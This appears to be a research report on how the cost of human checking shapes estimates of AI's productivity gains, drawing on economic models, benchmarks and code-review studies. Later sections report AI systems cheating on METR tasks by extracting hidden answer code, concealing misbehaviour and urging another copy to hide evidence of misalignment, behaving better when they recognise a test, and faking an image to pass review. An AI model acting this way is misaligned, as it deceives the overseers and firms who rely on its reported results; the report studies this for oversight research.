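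Oversight lowers two of these numbers. If each check takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, the saving falls from 30 to 20 per cent. If the check also makes AI unprofitable for a fifth of the affected tasks, the share falls from 5 to 4 per cent. The gain is then 0.48 per cent, about half what it was.

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a fall in the cost of one task raises total productivity in proportion to spending on that task. It omits the elasticity of substitution, σ, because how buyers adjust their purchases hardly matters when the change is small. Near-term estimates therefore do not depend on σ, the biggest uncertainty in the models of output, but they become less accurate as the gains get larger.

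### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used this method to estimate the gain over ten years. He combined existing estimates of which tasks AI could in principle do or speed up (the "exposed" tasks) with the savings measured in early trials. He borrowed a figure from a study of computer vision for the fraction of exposed tasks that firms would profit from automating.

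Acemoglu's estimate is small. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a scenario in which AI leaves GDP 1.6 per cent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, and describes this as only slightly more than Acemoglu's figure.

Acemoglu also applied a discount for hard tasks, where he expected AI to save less than in the early trials. In the example above, if AI saved 10 per cent instead of 30 on half of the affected tasks, the gain would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent. The discount may need to be larger to account for oversight, because when a task has no clear measure of success, AI has trouble learning it and a reviewer has trouble telling whether the AI did it well.

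### The 23 per cent from computer vision

The borrowed figure comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024). They identified 420 tasks in American jobs that a computer vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage or reading medical images. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of building a system that accurate, and compared that cost with what firms pay people to do the task. Vision tasks account for 1.6 per cent of all pay in American businesses outside farming. At the costs of the time, firms would have profited from automating tasks that account for 23 per cent of that pay, or about 0.4 per cent of all pay.

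Most of the other tasks fail the test because few firms do enough of them. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages, but a typical system costs $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Under the researchers' assumptions about employee benefits, interest and a five-year system life, a bakery would need about 150 bakers to recover those costs, even if data and computing were free.

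The study assumes that the system is as accurate as the worker it replaces. It counts the costs of engineering, data and computing, but not pay for anyone to check the system's work. If checking took half as long as the task used to take, the bakery would save half as much and would need about 300 bakers.

The effect on the profitable share would be smaller. Svanberg and colleagues find that doubling the value of each system raises the share from 23 to 30 per cent. If halving the value lowers the share by a similar amount, checking that takes half as long as the original task would reduce it to about 16 per cent, and checking that takes a tenth as long would reduce it to about 22. High fixed costs already make automation unprofitable for most firms in this study, so the cost of checking changes the decision for relatively few.

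Those fixed costs are now out of date. The study uses cloud prices from April 2023 and assumes that each firm trains a system for each task. Firms can now rent general-purpose models that read images and documents without special training. The study's closest case is its "bare-bones" one, where data and computing are free and the firm pays only for a small engineering team. The profitable share is then 49 per cent. As systems become cheaper to build, checking makes up more of the total cost, so the profitable share probably depends more on oversight now than in 2024.

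The study also leaves out cheap systems that do part of a job badly and need a person to do the rest. Accuracy is very expensive. In the study's formula, halving the error rate requires about 320 times as much data, so a firm might do better to buy a less accurate system and pay someone to catch its errors. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, lets the firm choose how accurate its AI should be, so the best choice for a task can be no automation, partial automation or full automation. A single profitable share no longer describes the firm's decision, and partly automated tasks still belong to f.

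### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use more recent data instead of the 23 per cent figure. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of that work people do with AI. For mid-2026, they estimate the first share at 14 per cent, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work, and the second at 10 per cent, based partly on a Census Bureau survey of firms. With labour at 60 per cent of costs and a saving of about 30 per cent, AI would so far have raised productivity by about 0.3 per cent.

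They then assume three sets of values for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Rise in GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
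| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, growth would be 2 per cent. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by about 3 per cent, and GDP rises by more because firms also invest in more machines. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce the runaway growth of some long-run models.

The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The results also vary too widely to support any particular claim about the size of the gains. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people judge AI's value, although the paper states that its views are not necessarily the company's.

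The model has no parameter for supervision. The technology determines whether each piece of AI work involves a worker, so a firm cannot add a check because it distrusts the system or drop one to save money. Checking enters only indirectly, through the starting values for the saving. Korinek and colleagues base these on "all-in" gains from trials and leading firms, which should account for whatever checking people did there. If those people checked less than a careful firm would, the starting values are too high.

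The share of work done with AI may also partly reflect oversight costs. It could be 40 per cent because firms are slow to adopt a profitable technology, or because checking makes the other 60 per cent unprofitable. The scenarios treat these cases alike, but the share will rise with time in the first case, while in the second it may stay where it is until checking gets cheaper.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, asking how long a task that suits today's AI takes with it, "counting the time spent checking and fixing the AI's work". About 30 per cent of respondents thought AI saves no time, while 49 per cent thought it cuts the time at least in half. The researchers used these answers as the time saving in 2030 and ran each respondent's answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 per cent in that year.

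They counted the answer "it takes longer" as no gain and no loss, since people could avoid using AI. That is reasonable if workers know when AI slows them down. But in Qi and Wang's model, workers who overrate the AI keep using it even though they complete less work.

### Savings estimated from conversations

Anthropic also studies conversations with Claude directly. Korinek and colleagues cite one of its estimates, which implies that AI cuts the time for a task by about 80 per cent. They use much smaller savings, close to those in trials. In their substantial scenario, a task in mid-2026 still takes about 70 per cent of its original time.

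The gap between the two figures is half the original time. Some of it may be time users spent checking or fixing answers afterwards, which the conversation does not record. But the two figures come from different tasks and methods, so the gap does not measure the time spent on oversight.

Since early 2026, the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has also adjusted its productivity estimates for whether Claude succeeds at the task. This corrects for failed work, but not for the time people spend finding the failures. Suppose AI cuts the time for a task by 80 per cent and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 56 per cent. If people redo every failed task by hand, the saving is 50 per cent. If they also check every result to find the failures, and each check takes a tenth of the original time, the saving falls to 40 per cent.

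The Index also classifies conversations by how people use the AI. People hand the whole task to Claude in about half of the use of its chat service and about three quarters of the use of its programming interface. Korinek and colleagues use these figures as a guide to how much AI work is automated. But someone who hands over a whole task may still read the result carefully, so the figures probably overstate the automation share.

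### Adding a checking cost

In the substantial scenario, work done with AI costs 64 per cent of what it would cost without AI. If people have to do more checking than they did in the trials, and this takes an extra 10 per cent of the original time, the cost rises to 74 per cent and the productivity gain falls from 3.2 to 2.2 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to all three scenarios.

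| Extra checking, as a share of the original time | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The simple formula somewhat overstates the gain in the extreme scenario, which is 13.4 per cent in the full model. The same amount of extra checking removes a larger share of the gain when AI saves less to begin with. AI stops being profitable once extra checks take more than about 26 per cent of the original time in the modest scenario, or about 55 per cent in the extreme scenario.

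The table assumes that every task needs the same amount of checking. If some need more than others, firms can avoid using AI where checking takes longest. Suppose a third of the AI work in the substantial scenario needs no extra checking, a third needs checking that takes 20 per cent of the original task time, and a third needs checking that takes 50 per cent. Firms stop using AI for the last third, and productivity rises by 1.5 per cent. If the same total amount of checking were spread evenly, productivity would rise by only 1.0 per cent.

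Supervision also affects GDP in a way the productivity formula does not capture. When AI replaces a worker entirely, the firm needs more capital and the worker can do something else, but the firm invests less if a person has to stay involved. The next table recalculates the substantial scenario using the model's equations. The calculation leaves out unemployment and AI's effect on research, so the figures in the first row are slightly higher than the published 8.3 and 5.4 per cent.

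| Substantial scenario | Rise in GDP by 2030 | GDP growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of AI work needs no worker | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| All AI work needs a worker, same cost saving | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| The same, with 10% extra checking | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| The same, with 20% extra checking | 1.9% | 2.9% |

Keeping a person in all AI work halves the rise in GDP, even if the work becomes no more expensive. Nearly all of the difference comes from investment, since AI then raises the capital stock by about 4 per cent instead of 14. Consumers would lose less than GDP does, because people would have to save, and so consume less, to pay for the extra capital. In every row the economy still grows faster than its 2 per cent rate without AI, so supervision suppresses growth only in the weak sense.

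### Bottlenecks in GATE

*GATE*, the model from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates the automation share from computing power. As developers train larger systems and run more copies of them, AI can do more tasks. The result depends on an assumed relation between computing power and automation, which users can change.

Several bottlenecks slow growth in the model. Productivity rises faster in some tasks than in others, as in Baumol's model. Building data centres and other capital quickly costs more than building them slowly, and energy limits how much computing the economy can use. Users can also add a fixed resource, such as land. They can choose between two extreme assumptions about workers who lose tasks to AI, either that they all move to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the workforce.

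None of these bottlenecks is human oversight. A user could imitate oversight by raising the computing power needed for full automation, but this would only delay automation, and some tasks might need human checks permanently. The fixed resource would be a permanent limit, but it limits production as a whole, so it could not distinguish tasks that need checks from those that do not.

Epoch also solves the model as if a benevolent planner chose all investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. The model therefore leaves out each firm's decision about whether AI is cheaper than a worker after including the cost of checking. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, which can slow investment. Firms that do not know how reliable their AI is might hesitate similarly, but the setting does not include what they would spend to find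 out.

### What the numbers leave open

The profitable share is the least certain number in these estimates. Acemoglu took it from one technology at one period's prices, and Korinek and colleagues assume a rate of use instead. In the vision study, changing only the assumptions about engineering, data and computing moves it from 23 to 49 per cent. Some evidence suggests the study's method is useful. Its measures explained about 11 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk in American data from 2010 to 2020, at least as much as earlier measures of exposure to automation. But this tests which workers lose their jobs, and is only weak evidence of whether firms would pay to check AI.

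The formula can also count a loss as a gain. Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which whoever makes a decision bears its full cost. When the claims firm's customers bear most of the harm from bad letters, unchecked AI costs the firm $27 a letter instead of $100, so the formula records a saving of 73 per cent. The full cost of the letter, including the harm to customers, is $252. An estimate based on firms' savings would therefore show productivity rising fastest where firms had stopped checking and others bore the cost of errors.

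To estimate the profitable share properly, economists would need to know how often AI gets each kind of task wrong, how many of those errors people catch, how long the checks take, and who pays for the errors that remain.

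## Experiments and tests: how reliable AI is and what checking costs

Researchers have measured AI's success rate on many kinds of work. They have studied reviewers less often, mainly in medicine and software, and have little evidence on what an undetected error costs.

### Reliability and the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a system's reliability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the time a person needs. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

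METR (2026) put this horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about 3 to 12 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The test is also too easy for newer models. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

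Few firms could use a system that fails half the time. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was about 27 minutes at 80 per cent success, compared with 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent, both on the earlier version of the tests. The last two rows of the table come from extending the curve that passes through those two points.

| Required success rate | Error rate (e) | Longest task for Opus 4.5, in human time |
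|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 20% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 5% | about 2 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | 1% | about 7 seconds (extrapolated) |

Seven seconds is not a realistic estimate of the 99 per cent horizon. METR does not report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no system could score 99 per cent. But even the measured part of the curve is steep. At the claims firm's prices, supervised AI was cheaper than a person only if its error rate was below about 11.5 per cent. On this curve, Opus 4.5 stayed below that rate only for software tasks of up to about nine minutes.

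An average success rate can also hide how consistently an AI succeeds or fails at particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm could tell these groups apart in advance, it could give GPT-5 the first third and keep the second for people. Otherwise, it would have to check everything.

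METR's tasks are also easier to specify and score than most work. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon means work that would take a new hire two hours, not someone who already knows the project. METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

### Cheating that looks like success

A measured error rate is only as accurate as the scoring. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a system as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

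The 50 per cent horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as its usual rule requires, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measure of what the model can do. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

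A scorer who missed the cheating would therefore have overstated the horizon at least 24-fold, relative to METR's usual rule. Firms face the same risk if they accept AI work because it passes an automatic test, since software that passes by reading the answers may not work.

An AI system can cheat without trying to hide it, but METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour. METR based this on its own observations and on incidents OpenAI had shared. The concealment included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

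### Whole paid projects

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of technical work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 freelance projects, mostly from Upwork, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. Three people compared each AI result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

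In October 2025, the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. About 46 per cent of the AI results were of poor quality and 36 per cent were incomplete, including a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Scores have since risen quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. Fable 5 still led in a July 2026 copy of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

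Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests later models on 122 public, long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent. The newest systems therefore still fail more than half of the tasks in at least one broad test. The tasks and scoring differ from those of the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between the two sets of results does not measure progress.

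The Remote Labor Index reports an "automation rate" of 15.8 per cent, but this does not mean that a client could automate 15.8 per cent of projects, because someone has to find the good results among the bad ones. Suppose a client has Fable 5 attempt every project and hires a freelancer at the usual price whenever the result is unacceptable. On an average project, this saves about $100 in freelance fees and costs about $4 for one person's review, so the client gains only if the AI costs less than about $96. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, so trying AI on everything could lose money. A client could still profit by using it only for the kinds of work it does well, such as audio editing or logo design.

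Reviews in this test took 11.4 minutes on average, less than 1 per cent of the time the original work took, and the reviewers agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. But the reviewers had the professional's version beside them, and many of the AI's failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced reviewers and longer reviews in response. Checking may take longer as AI improves, because the remaining errors are harder to see.

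The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate matched that of human reviewers on older models. On newer models, the judge's acceptance rate was far too high.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge could have caught as many as 88 per cent of GPT-5.5's bad projects, and about two thirds of the projects it accepted would still have been bad, because so few were good. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of producing it from the 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice this. Center for AI Safety staff explain that AI systems are still weak at using such software, so the AI judge shared a weakness with the systems it was judging.

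In this test, AI systems did not succeed less often on longer projects. They completed some long design and coding jobs in minutes but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizons are therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects AI can do.

### Savings after review and rework

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on office work more typical of salaried jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote or a report on an insurance claim. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI results with human ones without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human result on 47.6 per cent of these 220 tasks. By February 2026 the top score was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent, according to *What do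 “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

GDPval is unusual in estimating what happens to the savings when a person reviews the work. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and grading an AI result took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, assumed that a professional reviews the AI's result and does the task by hand if it is not good enough. The expected time is

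AI time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

where w is the win rate, the chance that the AI's result is better than a person's. The table shows how many times faster this is than working without AI. In the last column, the professional keeps asking the AI for a new version until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | No review or rework | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
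| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produces a result 90 times as fast as a professional, but with one review and any necessary rework, the whole task is only 12 per cent faster than doing it by hand. With GPT-4o, reviewing and redoing the work takes longer than doing it by hand. The AI saves time only if its win rate exceeds roughly the ratio of review time to the time the task takes by hand, which is about 27 per cent in this case.

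More reliable models save more time, but review still limits the gain. If GPT-5.2 Pro took as long as GPT-5 and its results needed the same review, a success rate of 74 per cent would make the work about 1.8 times as fast with one attempt. Even a model that never failed would make it only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. All of these tasks would be supervised, with v at about 0.27, so none would count towards the automation share.

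A firm might need more or less time than the graders' 109 minutes. The graders could compare the AI's work with a human version, which a firm would not have, but they also had to read that version and write a justification. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that review should get quicker with practice and that firms often review human work too, so the extra cost of checking AI may be smaller than it looks.

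The calculation also assumes that reviewers always judge correctly, but two experts agreed on which version was better only 71 per cent of the time. Many of these disagreements may be about taste. But when other experts rated the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they marked about 3 per cent of the failures, or nearly 2 per cent of everything GPT-5 produced, as catastrophic. This meant the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

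Patwardhan and colleagues do not include the cost of catastrophic mistakes in their estimate. GPT-5 saves about $55 on an average task that costs $361 without AI. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of catastrophic mistakes, this saving disappears once each missed mistake costs more than about $30,000. If they catch half, it disappears at about $6,000. Both thresholds leave out the catastrophic mistakes that people make, which favours the human worker in the comparison.

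### Developers who misjudge their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 developers working on large software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent. Instead, AI increased it by 19 per cent, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9 per cent of their time, too little to explain the whole slowdown. They also spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and working on suggestions they later threw away.

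The developers overrated AI, and that matters more today than the slowdown, which involved old models. Some workers in Qi and Wang's model make the same mistake. It also casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them after checking.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial were now about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. The comparison had also become unreliable, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the estimates are too low. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes the time it saves harder to measure.

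### How many errors people catch

Medicine offers better evidence on detection, because doctors can often find out later what the right answer was. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right in 20 per cent of cases and the very experienced ones in 46 per cent.

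These figures are roughly the two groups' detection rates. At the claims firm's prices, supervision does not pay at any error rate if reviewers catch fewer than 31 per cent of errors. The inexperienced radiologists caught fewer than that, although they could all classify most images correctly when the advice was right, so people who can do a task may still fail to notice when AI has done it wrong.

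A better arrangement can avoid much of this problem. In Sweden's MASAI trial (Hernström and colleagues, 2025, *Lancet Digital Health*), radiologists screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer. For half of the women, two radiologists read every image, as is usual. For the other half, an AI system scored each image for risk, one radiologist read every image, and a second read only those with the highest risk. With AI, radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. A follow-up in 2026 found that cancers appearing between screenings, some of which the radiologists had missed, were no more common in the AI group.

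MASAI is the strongest evidence that AI can reduce checking time without lowering detection. But a radiologist still looked at every image, so AI saved only second readings. The trial also relied on missed cancers eventually becoming visible. A firm that sends out a wrong legal opinion may never learn of the mistake, and in that case it cannot tell whether a quicker check works as well.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are trying. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in simulated luggage. When half the bags contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent. The experiment did not involve AI, and reviewing a letter is a different task from searching a picture. If the same pattern holds, reviewers would catch a smaller share of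 errors as AI became more reliable. Undetected errors would still become rarer. At the rates in the experiment, they would fall from 35 to 3 in every 1,000 cases, compared with 0.7 if reviewers still missed only 7 per cent of errors.

### Systems that recognise a test

All of these measurements assume that AI behaves in a test as it would at work, but there is evidence against this. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

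Models also act on this knowledge. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, when they believed they were being evaluated. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, also reasoned about the test environment.

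Suppose an AI system writes bad letters for the claims firm 5 per cent of the time, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always writes good letters for those. The firm would measure an error rate of 0.5 per cent. At that rate, the cheapest choice is to use the AI unchecked, at an expected cost of $27 a letter. At the true error rate of 5 per cent, the expected cost is $252 a letter. More tests of the same kind would make the firm more confident in the incorrect 0.5 per cent estimate.

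The firm would do better to check a random sample of the letters it sends, chosen after the AI has written them. The AI's writing then can't depend on which letters a person will read, although the AI could still make errors that reviewers tend to miss. Test results are more trustworthy for a system that is merely unreliable.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It adds that tests before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

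### From test scores to the automation share

GDPval tests only some kinds of office work, so a score of 74 per cent does not mean that AI can do 74 per cent of office work. It covers occupations in which most tasks are digital, and leaves out work that involves talking to people, using a company's own software or relying on knowledge nobody has written down. Its instructions are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index also excludes some work, including teamwork and projects that require contact with the client.

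Tests usually count tasks equally, whereas the economic models weight them by their cost or importance. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the original test, but these were worth 1.2 per cent of the total value. In another sample, the share by value could be higher than the share by number.

AI that scores high on these tests may also change what people do without removing them from the work. Brand and Burnham expect workers whose tasks AI can do well to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. To turn a score into an automation share, economists would need to know which results firms would accept without a check, which the tests do not measure.

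Rare, expensive errors matter most and are also the hardest to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a kind of error occurs less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester must check about 30,000 results and find none. At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, that would take one person about 27 years of full-time work, assuming the reviewer misses nothing and the model does not change. Even then, the tester would not know how much such an error would cost.

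## AI in use: what firms automate and what people still check

Firms cannot spend decades testing for rare errors, so they have to decide how closely to check AI's work before they know how reliable it is. Records from some software companies and AI laboratories show what they decided, and in most of these records, people check a smaller share of the work as AI does more of it.

### Code review under pressure

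Software developers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change is merged into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

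By the end of the study period, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month instead of 21, and AI had written about 90 per cent of them. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with developers whose AI use had not changed as the control group. Its preferred estimate is that AI raised output per developer by about 46 per cent. The rest of the increase came from company-wide changes, which may include some effects of AI that the method cannot isolate.

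The company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did.

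If the company had kept the share of pull requests with written comments at 39 per cent, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they actually did, volume could have risen only 1.7-fold. Output per developer could have risen by only about 13 per cent, instead of doubling. Review held output back less than this because the company relaxed it.

The company may have been right to do so. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be easy to maintain.

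Human review still caused some delay. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size. They received more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The company eventually let an automated reviewer approve some changes by itself, which moved that work out of f and into the automation share.

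AI-written code may get less review partly because of who uses AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The typical rate for AI-written ones was 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among heavy automators ("fleet operators" in the paper), the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

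### From code to finished software

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

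| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks at the later stages, including review. But reviewers normally see code only after a developer opens a pull request, and in proportional terms about three quarters of the decline in gains between lines of code and releases happens before then. Lines of code may be a misleading measure, though, because AI can write long-winded code. If we start from commits instead, about 85 per cent of the decline comes after the pull request.

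Review is only one possible reason for that later decline. Someone also has to test the software, decide what to release and prepare the release. Developers may put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. Many developers may also work alone, with no reviewer to wait for. A 20 per cent delay in review, like the one He and colleagues found, would postpone releases but could not by itself reduce a 2.5-fold gain to a 1.3-fold one.

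Demand may be another limit. In four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang suggest that the extra apps may be of low quality, or that users may take time to find them. Faster review would not help in either case.

They use the shrinking gains to estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This estimate is rare evidence on σ for AI itself and is slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, if people keep a quarter of all tasks, output rises 6.3-fold at σ = 0.25, compared with 8-fold at σ = 1/3.

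The estimate of σ would be too low if something other than human bottlenecks, such as larger releases, caused part of the decline. It also describes the stages of making one product. Across a whole economy, σ could be higher because buyers can switch to other products when one becomes scarce.

### Work that AI leads in the laboratories

AI developers use their own systems heavily and have published their own figures on how much human help those systems need. These companies also sell the technology they are measuring.

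In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its agents' tasks had gone. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention.

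An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of repairs, and a researcher who did not intervene may still have read the result carefully. The figure therefore does not measure v, the fraction of human time that remains. OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if researchers had done nothing but supervise, they could have spent only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work.

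Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude does 26 per cent of this work at AL4, the "leads" level, with only high-level supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the work, but no measured work reached AL5, so the fully automated share is still zero.

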